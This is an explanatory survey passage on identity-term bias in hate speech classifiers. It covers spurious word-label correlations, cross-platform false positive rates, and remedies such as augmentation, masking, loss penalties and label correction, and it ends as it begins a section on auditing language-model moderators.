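In an invented example, a researcher splits 20,000 texts, 10% of them hateful, into two equal halves. In the first half, she picks the five words with the highest hateful share among those that occur in at least 20 texts. She then calculates the hateful share of each of those words in the second half, with a 99% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small counts. She chooses 99% to keep the chance that any of the five intervals misses the true value at 5% or less.

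| Word | First half: hateful texts | Second half: hateful texts | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| stadium | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2% to 35% |
| parade | 9 of 25 (36%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 5% to 44% |
| lesbian | 14 of 40 (35%) | 11 of 44 (25%) | 12% to 44% |
| muslims | 64 of 200 (32%) | 57 of 190 (30%) | 22% to 39% |
| refugees | 27 of 90 (30%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 15% to 38% |

All five shares fell, and their average dropped from 35% to 21%. "Stadium" had the highest share at first but fell to slightly below the 10% expected for any word. "Muslims" barely changed, because its first estimate came from ten times as many texts. The last three words have intervals entirely above 10%, so their association with the label is probably real in this dataset. "Parade" may be associated with hate too, but 23 texts are too few to tell.

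Ramponi and Tonelli calculated their word rankings on the 80% of each dataset that they used for training. They do not report re-estimating the top words on the remaining 20%.

### What a random split can't show

When 30% of the texts containing "muslims" are labelled hateful in both halves of a random split, the pattern is stable, but it may still result from how the texts were collected. Both halves come from the same collection and share its faults. If the dataset's builder found the texts by searching for "islam terrorism", both halves consist of results from that search.

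Waseem and Hovy's dataset is an extreme case because one account posted 1,915 of the racist tweets. A random split would put about 950 of them in each half, so that person's favorite words would look like reliable signs of racism in both. Splitting by author, which keeps each person's texts on one side, is a stricter test. In this dataset it would leave one side with almost no racist tweets, which would at least make the reliance on one author obvious.

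Gardner and colleagues point out that a model can use an association between an identity term and a label to score well on a test set collected in the same way as its training data, but it will fail on a test set where the term carries no information about the label.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why some associations are more likely than others to break down elsewhere. He imagines restaurant reviews in which every sentence names a food and then describes it. In his model, a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaints. In the simplest case,

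P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) ÷ 2

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a sentence is positive, so the word is correlated with the label without affecting it. Among reviewers who dislike pizza, α would be negative and the association would reverse. "Delicious" is a safer cue because its association with praise comes from its meaning, which is less likely to change between groups of reviewers.

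The two kinds of word can look identical in a table of counts. Eisenstein therefore argues that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the subject. He also objects to Gardner and colleagues' requirement that no single word be informative about the label. Even in his tiny invented language, meeting that requirement would take a perfect balance of negated and plain sentences, so real data will almost never meet it.

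*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on but that don't determine it. A group's name is irrelevant in "I live with two Muslims", but the label partly depends on it in "I hate Muslims". This is a reason to expect group names to occur with hateful labels in many datasets, even though a name alone is poor evidence of hate.

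### The same words on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli tested this by comparing datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. They chose datasets whose builders had avoided keyword searches and had clearly separated hate speech from other offensive language. They also adjusted the labels to match, for example by counting attacks on political groups on Gab as non-hateful. Search terms and definitions should therefore explain less of the difference between the four datasets than in most comparisons, although the builders still sampled in different ways.

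They ranked the words in each dataset by a weighted version of PMI with the hateful label. The lists also contain word fragments, some of them parts of slurs.

| Dataset | Hateful texts | Identity terms in the top ten | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8% | gay, women | a swear word, a sexist insult, fragments |
| Twitter | 5% | none | hate, idiot, idiots, trump, people, "rt" (retweet), fragments |
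| Gab | 7% | white, jews, jew, islam, muslim, whites, women | fragments |
| Stormfront | 11% | white, black, jews, whites, blacks, jew | a racial slur, race, fragments |
| All four combined | | white, black, jews, women, jew | hate, people, fragments |

The top terms differ a good deal between platforms. Stormfront's list is mostly about race, and Gab's has more about religion. "Rt" and "trump" rank high only on Twitter and are not in the combined top ten, which does include "jews" and "women".

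The combined ranking is weaker evidence of persistence across platforms than it seems. Ramponi and Tonelli rescaled each platform's scores to run from 0 to 1, took logarithms and averaged them. The printed formula can't produce a positive score, yet they describe words scoring at least 0.33 as highly informative, so they presumably added 1 before taking the logarithm. In that case, a word with the highest score on two platforms and no association on the other two would score 0.5, well above the threshold. "Jews" and "women" are each in the top ten on two of the four platforms. This shows that neither association is peculiar to one dataset, but not that both hold everywhere.

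The rankings also depend on the statistic and the label. The paper that introduced the Stormfront dataset ranked words by a plain difference in PMI, and its list consisted mostly of insults such as "scum", along with "homosexuals". Ramponi and Tonelli's weighting ranked "white", "black" and "jews" highest on nearly the same texts. For Founta and colleagues' tweets, Wiegand and colleagues found only swear words, slurs and insults in the top ten, because they counted all abuse as positive. Ramponi and Tonelli counted only hateful tweets as positive and merely abusive ones as negative, so most swear words ranked lower.

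Correlations between keywords and labels differ between datasets, so they can be used to identify a dataset. *idSCD* (2026) treats the full set of these correlations as a dataset's fingerprint and uses it to infer whether a given model was trained on that dataset.

### Authentic and spurious words

The 200 words and fragments that Ramponi and Tonelli sorted into authentic and spurious signs of hate came from the top of this combined list. They also separated the items related to identity from the rest, which gives four categories:

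| | Authentic | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Related to identity | slurs, including reclaimed ones, and stereotyping terms | white, black, jews, women, muslim, gay |
| Not related to identity | hate, stupid, disgusting, kill, filthy | people, country, illegal, bunch, kids |

The published lists of spurious items, on which both annotators agreed, contain 40 items related to identity and 82 others. So the annotators judged that at least 122 of the 200 strongest signs of hate across the four platforms were words or fragments that a detector should not count as signs of hate.

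The division is sensible for most words, but some cases look arbitrary. "Racist" and "kill" are authentic, while "racism", "murdered", "genocide" and "burn" are spurious. "Illegal" is an ordinary adjective in most texts but also a hostile noun for immigrants. The annotators saw only five example posts for each item, so its category partly depends on which posts they happened to see.

"Jews" and "women" are spurious by this classification, yet they are among the most persistent words in the ranking. Both would count as authentic if spurious associations were defined as those that fail to recur. They recur because people who attack a group usually name it, on any platform. Recurrence in a second dataset rules out an accident of the first, such as "football", but it doesn't make a group's name a fair reason to flag a text.

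### False positives on other platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli then trained a BERT classifier on each platform and tested it on all four. They measured the false positive rate on harmless posts that contained one of the 40 spurious identity terms. The table gives the results for the unmodified models, averaged over three training runs. (They also tried removing and masking the terms before training.)

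| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Twitter | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 11.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Twitter | 29.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| Gab | 29.2% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| Stormfront | 17.9% | 5.6% | 25.6% | 15.7% |

The model trained on Twitter wrongly flagged 11% of these posts on its own platform and between 30% and 42% on the others. Its rates on those other platforms varied by 4 or 5 points between training runs, far less than the increase. The posts that the classifiers in this study wrongly flagged include the question "what have jews done to you?"

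The Twitter model's false positive rate on posts with identity terms nearly quadrupled on Stormfront, but its F1 score, the standard accuracy measure, fell only from 68.8 on Twitter data to 67.7. A developer who looked only at F1 would conclude that the model had transferred well.

Moving to new data doesn't fully explain the increase, however. All four models had their lowest false positive rate on Twitter, so harmless tweets with identity terms seem to be easy to classify. On Gab, the model trained there wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless posts, while the model trained on Reddit flagged only 20%. Comparing models on the same test posts is fairer, and the Twitter model then did worst on all four platforms, including Twitter. Its false positive rate of 11% on Twitter looked good because those posts were easy to classify.

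A low false positive rate isn't always a good sign either. The Stormfront model wrongly flagged fewer than 6% of the harmless tweets with identity terms, but that may be because it flagged fewer tweets of every kind. Its F1 score on Twitter was 58.2, the lowest in the study for an unmodified model.

Other false positives on new data involve more than a name. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the neutral tweets with the highest hate scores in a one-day sample of Twitter and found that many mentioned someone else's hate speech. One asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Among the highest-scoring tweets in Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, tweets that were offensive but not hateful outnumbered hateful ones.

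### Six datasets tested against one another

Wiegand and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on the six datasets they had compared for sampling bias, training a classifier on each and testing it on the other five. The table gives F1 scores, and those in bold come from training and testing on different parts of the same dataset.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
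|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 80.5 on its own data and between 53 and 62 on the other datasets. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 47 on the Wikipedia comments. The Wikipedia comments and Founta and colleagues' tweets were both collected through boosted random sampling. Classifiers trained on these two datasets worked almost as well on each other's data as on their own, although one set consists of discussions among editors and the other of tweets.

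The columns show how much a classifier gains from being trained on the same dataset it is tested on. On Founta and colleagues' tweets, the classifier trained on that dataset beat the best classifier trained on another by 1.5 points. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the gap was almost 16 points, about twice the next largest. Such a gap would be expected if the dataset had many cues of its own, such as "commentator" and the habits of a few prolific users. Wiegand and colleagues concluded that bias in the data had caused the high score when the classifier was trained and tested on this dataset, and they recommend testing classifiers on datasets other than the one they were trained on.

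Different definitions probably also explain part of the gap. Waseem and Hovy labeled sexism and racism, while the Wikipedia and Founta datasets include insults that don't target a group. A perfect detector of sexism and racism would miss most of those insults. Wiegand and colleagues reduced every dataset to two labels to make them comparable, but the original annotators were still looking for different things. The experiment also measures the combined effect of all of a dataset's peculiarities, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from identity terms.

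According to *PersonaHate* (2026), hate speech detectors often perform well on one dataset and poorly on others. The paper proposes synthetic training texts as a remedy. A model trained on them scored 89.8 on a benchmark written by language models and 70.9 on HateXplain, which consists of real posts. The gap may partly arise because the first benchmark resembles the training texts.

### From one target group to another

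A classifier that uses group names as evidence should have trouble detecting hate against groups that weren't attacked in its training data. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on hate against one group at a time and tested it on hate against the others. To keep the sources constant, they drew equal numbers of hateful texts about each group from the same four datasets, then added non-hateful texts until 30% of each group's collection was hateful.

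F1 scores often fell from over 70 to below 40 when classifiers were tested on hate against a group they weren't trained on. The classifier trained on hate against Jews scored 79.9 on that target but 25.5 on hate against Muslims and Arabs and 14.3 on hate against women. The classifier trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs did better in the other direction, scoring 57.3 on hate against Jews. The classifier trained on hate against women did better on hate against men (58.6) than the one trained on hate against men (47.2), probably because it had about 15 times as many training texts.

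The type of group mattered more than its social standing:

| Trained on hate by | Religion | Race or ethnicity | Gender or sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78.5 | 56.3 | 30.2 |
| Race or ethnicity | 73.7 | 76.6 | 41.8 |
| Gender or sexuality | 48.4 | 48.1 | 70.9 |

Classifiers trained on racial or religious hate did especially badly on hate based on gender or sexuality. Yoder and colleagues suggest that transfer between race and religion is easier because people who post hate speech often confuse the two, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. Some texts were in both collections, which may have raised the scores if a text was in the training set of one and the test set of the other.

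These results fit the idea that classifiers rely on identity terms, but they don't prove it. Yoder and colleagues also listed the words most typical of hate against each group. Most were identity terms, many of them derogatory, but the lists also included "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ people. A classifier that ignored identity terms could still fail to transfer because it had learned stereotypes about one group and not another. Repeating the experiment with identity terms hidden would separate the two explanations.

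*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that general hate speech and misogyny share some signal, but that classifiers trained on general hate speech transfer to misogyny only to a limited extent. An overall hate speech score can therefore hide poor detection of hate against women, much as an overall false positive rate can hide errors on one identity term.

### When every text names a group

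A dataset builder could try to prevent a classifier from relying on group names by including them in both hateful and harmless texts. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, studied such a dataset. Its builders had searched Twitter for sentences in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women were the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". Annotators labeled 57% of the results hateful. Since every text names one of the groups, a classifier can't separate the labels by whether a group is named, although one group's name could still be more common under one label.

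Parent and colleagues suspected that the search had created a different bias, towards a single sentence pattern. They trained three simple classifiers on the dataset and tested how well they picked out attacks on identity groups among more varied tweets from another collection. Earlier annotators had judged all of these test tweets implicitly abusive.

| Test data | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
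|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| Varied tweets | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Varied tweets, hate against the same four groups | 58.3 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Varied tweets, hate against other groups | 52.3 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Varied tweets, after adding some of them to the training data | 64.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

F1 scores fell by 15 to 21 points on the varied tweets. Parent and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. The negative examples in the new test were unusually hard, since nearly all were abusive in some other way, but replacing them with harmless tweets lowered two of the three scores further. Target groups missing from the training data explained only part of the drop, because the classifiers also did much worse on hate against the four groups they had trained on than they had on data from their own datasets.

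They concluded that the search pattern had biased the dataset. There is good evidence that the datasets differ, but weaker evidence that sentence structure is responsible. Adding some of the varied tweets to the training data would help with almost any difference, including one in the annotators' definitions, which Parent and colleagues acknowledge probably varied. Classifiers of these types also usually use word counts, which leave out sentence structure. If these did too, the associations that failed to hold on the other dataset were probably with vocabulary, such as the negative verbs that the builders had searched for.

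## Experiments that try to break the association

In a small experiment, Parent and colleagues added varied tweets to their training data, retrained the classifiers and checked whether the scores changed. Most remedies for identity-term bias work this way, so they can also reveal its causes. If a classifier stops flagging "I am a gay man" after a researcher adds harmless texts containing "gay", a shortage of such texts was at least part of the cause.

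Almost any change to the training data alters a classifier's errors a little, so the experiment needs a control. A classifier that simply flags less text will also produce fewer false positives, so the researcher has to check how much hate speech it misses.

### Adding harmless texts

Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts to their dataset containing the identity terms that were most over-represented in toxic comments. For each term, they added enough to bring its toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because their network was sensitive to length. They took the texts from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. When they checked 1,000 of them, 99.5% were.

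The remedy added only 4,620 harmless texts, which enlarged the training set by 3.6%. Judging by the rounded word frequencies, "gay" would account for about 3,200 of them. In the naive Bayes classifier, adding that many would lower the score for "gay" from 58% to about 10%.

As a control, Dixon and colleagues trained another set of networks with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles.

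| Training data | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With passages containing the terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The random passages made the bias slightly worse, while the chosen ones cut the false positive equality difference by 29% and barely reduced AUC. Both sets were the same size and came from the same source, so this is good evidence that the balance of labels for each term caused some of the errors. The result doesn't show whether sampling or labeling caused the imbalance, because extra harmless texts would offset it in either case.

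Most of the bias remained. If the sums are again totals for ten training runs, a term's false positive rate still differed from the overall rate by about 11 percentage points on average, down from 15. Encyclopedia articles are written differently from comments, so the networks may have learned that "gay" is harmless there without learning that it is also harmless in a short personal remark.

### Swapping men and women

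Park and colleagues added copies of the texts in the sexist tweets dataset with male and female terms swapped, so that "man" and "woman" would be about equally common under each label. As a second remedy, they replaced the word2vec vectors with a version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. As a third, they trained the network first on Founta and colleagues' less biased tweets, then on the sexist tweets dataset at a lower learning rate.

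These are the results for the plain GRU network:

| Remedy | AUC on original test | AUC on templates | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Corrected vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Gender swap | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Corrected vectors and swap | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Training on other tweets first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
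| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

In one network, swapping alone reduced the false positive gap between the genders from 25 percentage points to 4. It helped the other two networks less, leaving gaps of about 10 points. The corrected vectors slightly widened the gap in all three networks. This suggests that most of the bias came from the labeled tweets, which matches Steed and colleagues' results for Wikipedia comments. But the vectors were only the starting point for training, and training on the sexist tweets could have restored what the correction had removed.

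Park and colleagues call the combination of corrected vectors and swapping the most effective remedy, because it cut the two gaps by 98% and 89% while lowering AUC by about 1.5%. But the network's AUC on the templates was only 0.667, so it still often confused offensive and inoffensive sentences, though about equally for men and women. Using all three remedies together left a larger gap but raised that AUC to 0.854, and to 0.912 for the network with attention. A website would probably be better off with one of these two networks, even though they scored lowest on the original test.

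The original test overstates how much a remedy hurts a network's performance, because treating "woman" as a sign of sexism raises the network's score on that test.

Swapping can also make labels wrong. If a tweet that calls women unfit to commentate on football becomes a tweet about men, the copy keeps the label "sexist", which may no longer be right. For *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) used software to replace gendered words with neutral ones in 60% of the eligible texts from three Twitter datasets. They did not check the labels afterwards and acknowledge that some texts, especially those built on gender stereotypes, may have stopped being hateful.

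### Replacing a name with something more general

Badjatiya and colleagues changed the words themselves. They replaced each word on a list with a more general substitute, so that the classifier would see less of which group a text named. They tried several substitutes:

- the part of speech, so that "Muhammad" becomes "NOUN"
- the type of entity, such as person or organization
- a random choice among the word and its nearest neighbors in a set of word vectors
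- a broader term from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy
- a dummy word whose vector is the average of the original word's and its neighbors' vectors

They tested the results on Dixon and colleagues' templates. The bias measure in the table adds up how far each term's pinned AUC is from the overall AUC, so a lower score means less bias.

| Substitute | AUC on templates | Bias |
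|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 2.785 |
| None, but with harmless texts added | 0.957 | 1.699 |
| Entity type | 0.945 | 2.893 |
| Part of speech | 0.958 | 1.053 |
| Random neighbor | 0.910 | 3.480 |
| Broader term, best of six settings | 0.958 | 1.634 |
| Average vector | 0.971 | 0.629 |

The average vector cut the measured bias by 77%, and the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments hardly changed (0.955, against 0.957 without it). Part of this reduction is automatic, because the classifier can't treat "gay" and "straight" differently if both turn into nearly the same dummy word. When Badjatiya and colleagues gave the classifier each identity term alone, the variation between its scores was zero to four decimal places, which suggests that they replaced the words in the test as well.

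Random neighbors made the bias worse, perhaps because the neighbors of a group's name include other words common in toxic comments. At its lowest setting, WordNet replaced "queer" with a homophobic slur and "straight" with "homosexual". Even the best substitute left some sentences close to the threshold, such as "He is a gay", which fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

### Removing and masking

Ramponi and Tonelli compared two ways of hiding their 40 spurious identity terms from BERT during training, deleting them and replacing them all with one special mark. They left the test posts unchanged. For the classifier trained on Twitter, the table gives the false positive rate on harmless posts containing the terms and, in brackets, the F1 score on all posts.

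| Change to the training tweets | Twitter | Reddit | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% (68.8) | 29.9% (60.6) | 41.7% (66.0) | 40.2% (67.7) |
| Identity terms deleted | 7.0% (67.7) | 17.5% (58.8) | 28.0% (65.7) | 21.7% (67.0) |
| Identity terms masked | 5.4% (66.7) | 12.6% (57.7) | 24.1% (65.1) | 11.6% (63.1) |
| Other spurious words deleted | 13.8% (67.9) | 37.5% (60.3) | 48.8% (65.4) | 54.2% (65.8) |

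The last row is a control. Deleting the other spurious items, such as "people" and "country", raised the false positive rate on all four platforms, so the improvement doesn't come from deleting words in general. The classifier may have relied more on group names after losing other cues. With training data from the other three platforms, deleting the same items changed the rates by less than three points.

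Masking worked better than deletion for every training set and test platform. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when a name is deleted, the classifier transfers the association to the surrounding words. With masking, the classifier can attach the association to the special mark, which never occurs in real posts.

Across all 16 combinations of training and test platform, masking halved the average false positive rate, from 22% to 11%. F1 fell in 14 of the 16 combinations, and the average change across all 16 was a drop of 1.8 points. The drop from 67.7 to 63.1 on Stormfront was one of the largest. Since false positives became rarer, F1 most likely fell because the classifiers missed more hate.

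### Hate that depends on the name

Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 group terms from both the training and test posts from Gab. After the deletion, BERT wrongly flagged 10% of *New York Times* articles, down from 22%, but it also caught fewer of the hateful Gab posts, 60.1% instead of 66.8%.

They also deleted random subsets of the 25 terms before training a logistic regression. The more terms they deleted, the fewer articles it flagged and the worse it became at detecting hate on Gab. This gradual effect is further evidence that the terms influenced its predictions on both the articles and the Gab posts.

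Some hateful sentences become ambiguous without the identity term. Röttger and colleagues' harmless test sentence "Artists are parasites to our society" would be hateful if it were about Muslims. WordNet's broader term for "muslim" is "person". If a program also replaced "artist" with "person", the two sentences would become identical, and any classifier would get one of them wrong. Deleting the term is worse, since it turns "I hate women" into "I hate".

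Replacing the name of every protected group with the same placeholder would still let a classifier detect that a sentence names such a group, if the test texts used the placeholder too. That would be enough for "I hate women", but not for a sentence that relies on a stereotype of one group, such as a remark that its members belong in the kitchen. Masking names is therefore safest in ordinary, harmless sentences, which a good classifier could handle without it.

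### Penalizing reliance on a name

To keep the names in the text, Kennedy and colleagues changed the training objective instead:

loss = classification loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the group terms in the text

Here φ(w) is the importance of the word w according to sampling and occlusion, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ averages over many contexts, the penalty makes the model less likely to treat "Muslims" as hateful in general, but the model can still learn that "Muslims" together with an insult is hateful.

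| Method, trained on Gab | Precision | Recall | F1 | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22% |
| Group terms deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 17% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 10% |

The strong penalty removed as many false positives from the news articles as deletion did and caught far more hate. But precision on the Gab posts (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) fell by more than five points. The weak penalty removed only about a quarter of the errors on news articles. Its precision and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags) rose slightly, but these gains are uncertain because ordinary BERT's recall varied by about seven points between runs.

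A simpler version of the penalty, which masked the word only in the sentence where it appeared, lowered precision to 60.6. That version also discouraged the model from using "women" in "I hate women", where the word should matter.

After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, and "jews" fell 773. "Poisoned", "infection" and "blamed" rose into the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned more from context. The new top 20 also includes "stayed" and "ought", so the model probably learned other accidental patterns in the data too.

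### Making a model forget which group a text names

Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, tried to remove the information inside the network. In their design, BERT converts a comment into numbers, and separate classifiers use those numbers to predict toxicity and the group mentioned. Training adjusts BERT to help the toxicity classifier and hinder the group classifier:

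change to BERT = −η × (gradient of toxicity loss − λ × gradient of group loss)

η is the size of each step, and λ sets how strongly BERT works against the group classifier. Some versions still rewarded BERT for detecting whether a comment mentioned any group at all, on the theory that this helps to recognize toxicity.

On 43,000 comments from Civil Comments, the corrected models had F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.64, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary model. To test the models on unfamiliar groups, Schäfer and colleagues removed from the training data every comment that mentioned a religion, then tested the models on such comments. The ordinary model scored 0.57 and the best corrected model 0.59, but they ran each model only once, so the gain of 0.02 could be due to chance. On other datasets, the corrected models did about as well as the ordinary one.

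BERT's representations also contained little information about the group for the correction to remove. The classifier that predicted the group from them had an average F1 of only 0.07 before the correction and 0.05 after it. A toxicity model can rely heavily on "gay" without storing enough information to distinguish 24 groups.

For comparison, Schäfer and colleagues built an automated version of Ramponi and Tonelli's deletion method. The automated version lowered F1 from 0.64 to 0.55, but it deleted 751 different words, including "world" and "europe", because it selected words statistically instead of having people sort them. The drop is therefore stronger evidence against deleting too many words than against the original method.

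### Minimal edits

Unlike swapping identity terms, a minimal edit changes the label, and it keeps as much of the text as possible. Samory and colleagues trained Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a codebook of types of sexism, then asked them to make sexist messages non-sexist with minimal edits. For example, a worker might change "Women are too emotional to lead" to "Women are not too emotional to lead". Both versions contain "women", so the word has a lift of 1 within the pair, and a classifier has to use other words to tell them apart.

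Unlike Wikipedia passages, the edited harmless text has the same style and subject as the hateful original. However, someone has to write every edit, and its effect depends on what the writer changes. If the worker had written "People are too emotional to lead", the two versions would differ only in the name of the group, and the pair would strengthen the association. Writers who always add "not" would make negation a new proxy for the harmless label. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) is about the bias that such edited data can introduce into detectors of sexism and hate speech.

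### Automated methods that mostly failed

The remedies so far require someone to choose the words or write the texts. Zhou and colleagues tested methods that had reduced reliance on spurious cues in other language tasks, but they worked much less well for detecting toxic language.

One method trains two models together. A simple model uses only how often a tweet contains words from a list, and a full model uses the whole tweet. The simple model already accounts for what the listed words predict, which encourages the full model to rely more on the rest of the text. Only the full model is used after training. With a list of swear words, slurs and identity terms, this method reduced the false positive rate on harmless tweets with swear words from 65% to 45%. On harmless tweets with identity terms, the rate rose from 10.2% to 11.2%, and overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

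Zhou and colleagues could not build a useful version of their method for identity terms alone. A model that saw only those terms was right 63% of the time, the same as if it had labeled every tweet harmless. The method needs a cue that strongly predicts the label across the whole dataset, and identity terms are too rare to do that.

Other methods discard two thirds of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the assumption that easy examples contain the most spurious cues. DataMaps tracks a model during training and sorts examples into easy, hard and ambiguous, based on how confident the model is in the correct label and how much that confidence varies. The table compares the resulting classifiers on tweets containing identity terms. The last column is estimated from the published F1 scores. Together with the false positive rates, these scores imply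 that the test set has 293 harmless and 309 toxic tweets with identity terms.

| Training tweets | Correlation of identity terms with toxicity | Harmless tweets flagged | Toxic tweets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 10.2% | 11% |
| Random third | 0.035 | 9.3% | 12% |
| AFLite third | 0.043 | 11.3% | 9% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 7.4% | 14% |
| Hardest third | 0.008 | 6.3% | 14% |
| Easiest third | 0.077 | 5.9% | 19% |

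The association was almost ten times as strong in the easiest third as in the hardest, but the two classifiers wrongly flagged nearly the same share of harmless tweets.

The estimated misses explain much of this. The classifier trained on the easiest third flagged fewer tweets of both kinds, so its low false positive rate isn't evidence that it handled identity terms better. Training on the hardest third also mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. That classifier made about 62 mistakes on the 602 tweets, compared with about 63 for the classifier trained on all the data. These results don't contradict Dixon and colleagues' experiment, which changed the balance for particular terms and left the rest of the data alone. Filtering changes the difficulty, vocabulary and label quality of the training data at once, so it is a poor test of any one association's effect.

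### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues had more success changing labels, though they did this for dialect rather than group names. They used GPT-3, a language model, to translate tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. They then changed a tweet's toxic label if a classifier judged the translation harmless. This affected 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

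The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, lower than with any of the automated methods, while the overall F1 score fell by less than a point. On a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, the gap between the shares of Black and white users' tweets that were flagged shrank from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. This suggests that biased labels caused some of the errors. The researchers warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English and can add toxic language.

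The method doesn't carry over to identity terms. A greeting means the same in either dialect, so both versions should have the same label, but replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a sentence may change the correct label. People would have to review the labels, as in the experiments with hidden names proposed earlier.

### Better on one measure, worse on another

Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of attribution methods also compared six standard ways to reduce bias in BERT on Civil Comments. None improved every measure of fairness for race, gender and religion. Adding copies of comments with the identity terms swapped to the training data reduced how much predictions shifted when the race in a comment changed, from an average of 3.2 points to 0.5. But the gap between real comments about Black people and those about white people grew from 10 to 18 points for missed toxicity, and from 0.5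 to 5.9 points for false positives. Garg and colleagues had warned that swap tests and error rates on real comments can conflict in this way.

Balancing the labels within each group, as Dixon and colleagues had done for single terms, reduced the differences in false positive rates between religions but increased them for race and gender. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to be fair, its false positive rates for the three religions became much more similar, but its accuracy for them became slightly less similar.

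Wang and colleagues then trained models with penalties like Kennedy and colleagues', using several ways of measuring a word's importance. The penalties consistently reduced the differences between groups in how often the models missed toxicity, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Combining them with an older remedy worked better than using either alone. An earlier study by other researchers had less encouraging results, possibly because it chose the penalty's strength based on accuracy, while Wang and colleagues chose it to balance accuracy and fairness. But they chose a separate model for each measure of fairness, so the results don't show that one model can do well on all of them.

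For language models that generate text, cleaner data has had even less predictable effects. Görge and colleagues filtered out stereotyped sentences and added swapped versions, using a language model to keep the grammar and facts correct. The data became less biased, but when they trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters further on it, the models did not consistently do better on tests of bias. They also criticize studies that compare a model trained further on cleaned data with the original model, because the extra training alone could change the result. A fair comparison needs a second model trained further on the uncleaned data. Dixon and colleagues needed their random passages for the same reason.

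## Audits of large language models and moderation services

The experiments so far used classifiers trained on labeled datasets that researchers could count, edit and train on again. Many systems in use in 2025 and 2026 don't allow this. A website may instruct a large language model to label a text as hateful or not, without training it on a particular hate speech dataset, or it may use a commercial service with unpublished training data. Outsiders can only send texts to these systems and record the answers, which is called a black-box audit.

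Errors like the one on "I am a gay man" still occur. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, includes a harmless sentence whose writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and one example is not enough to estimate how common the error is.

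### The same sentence about seven groups

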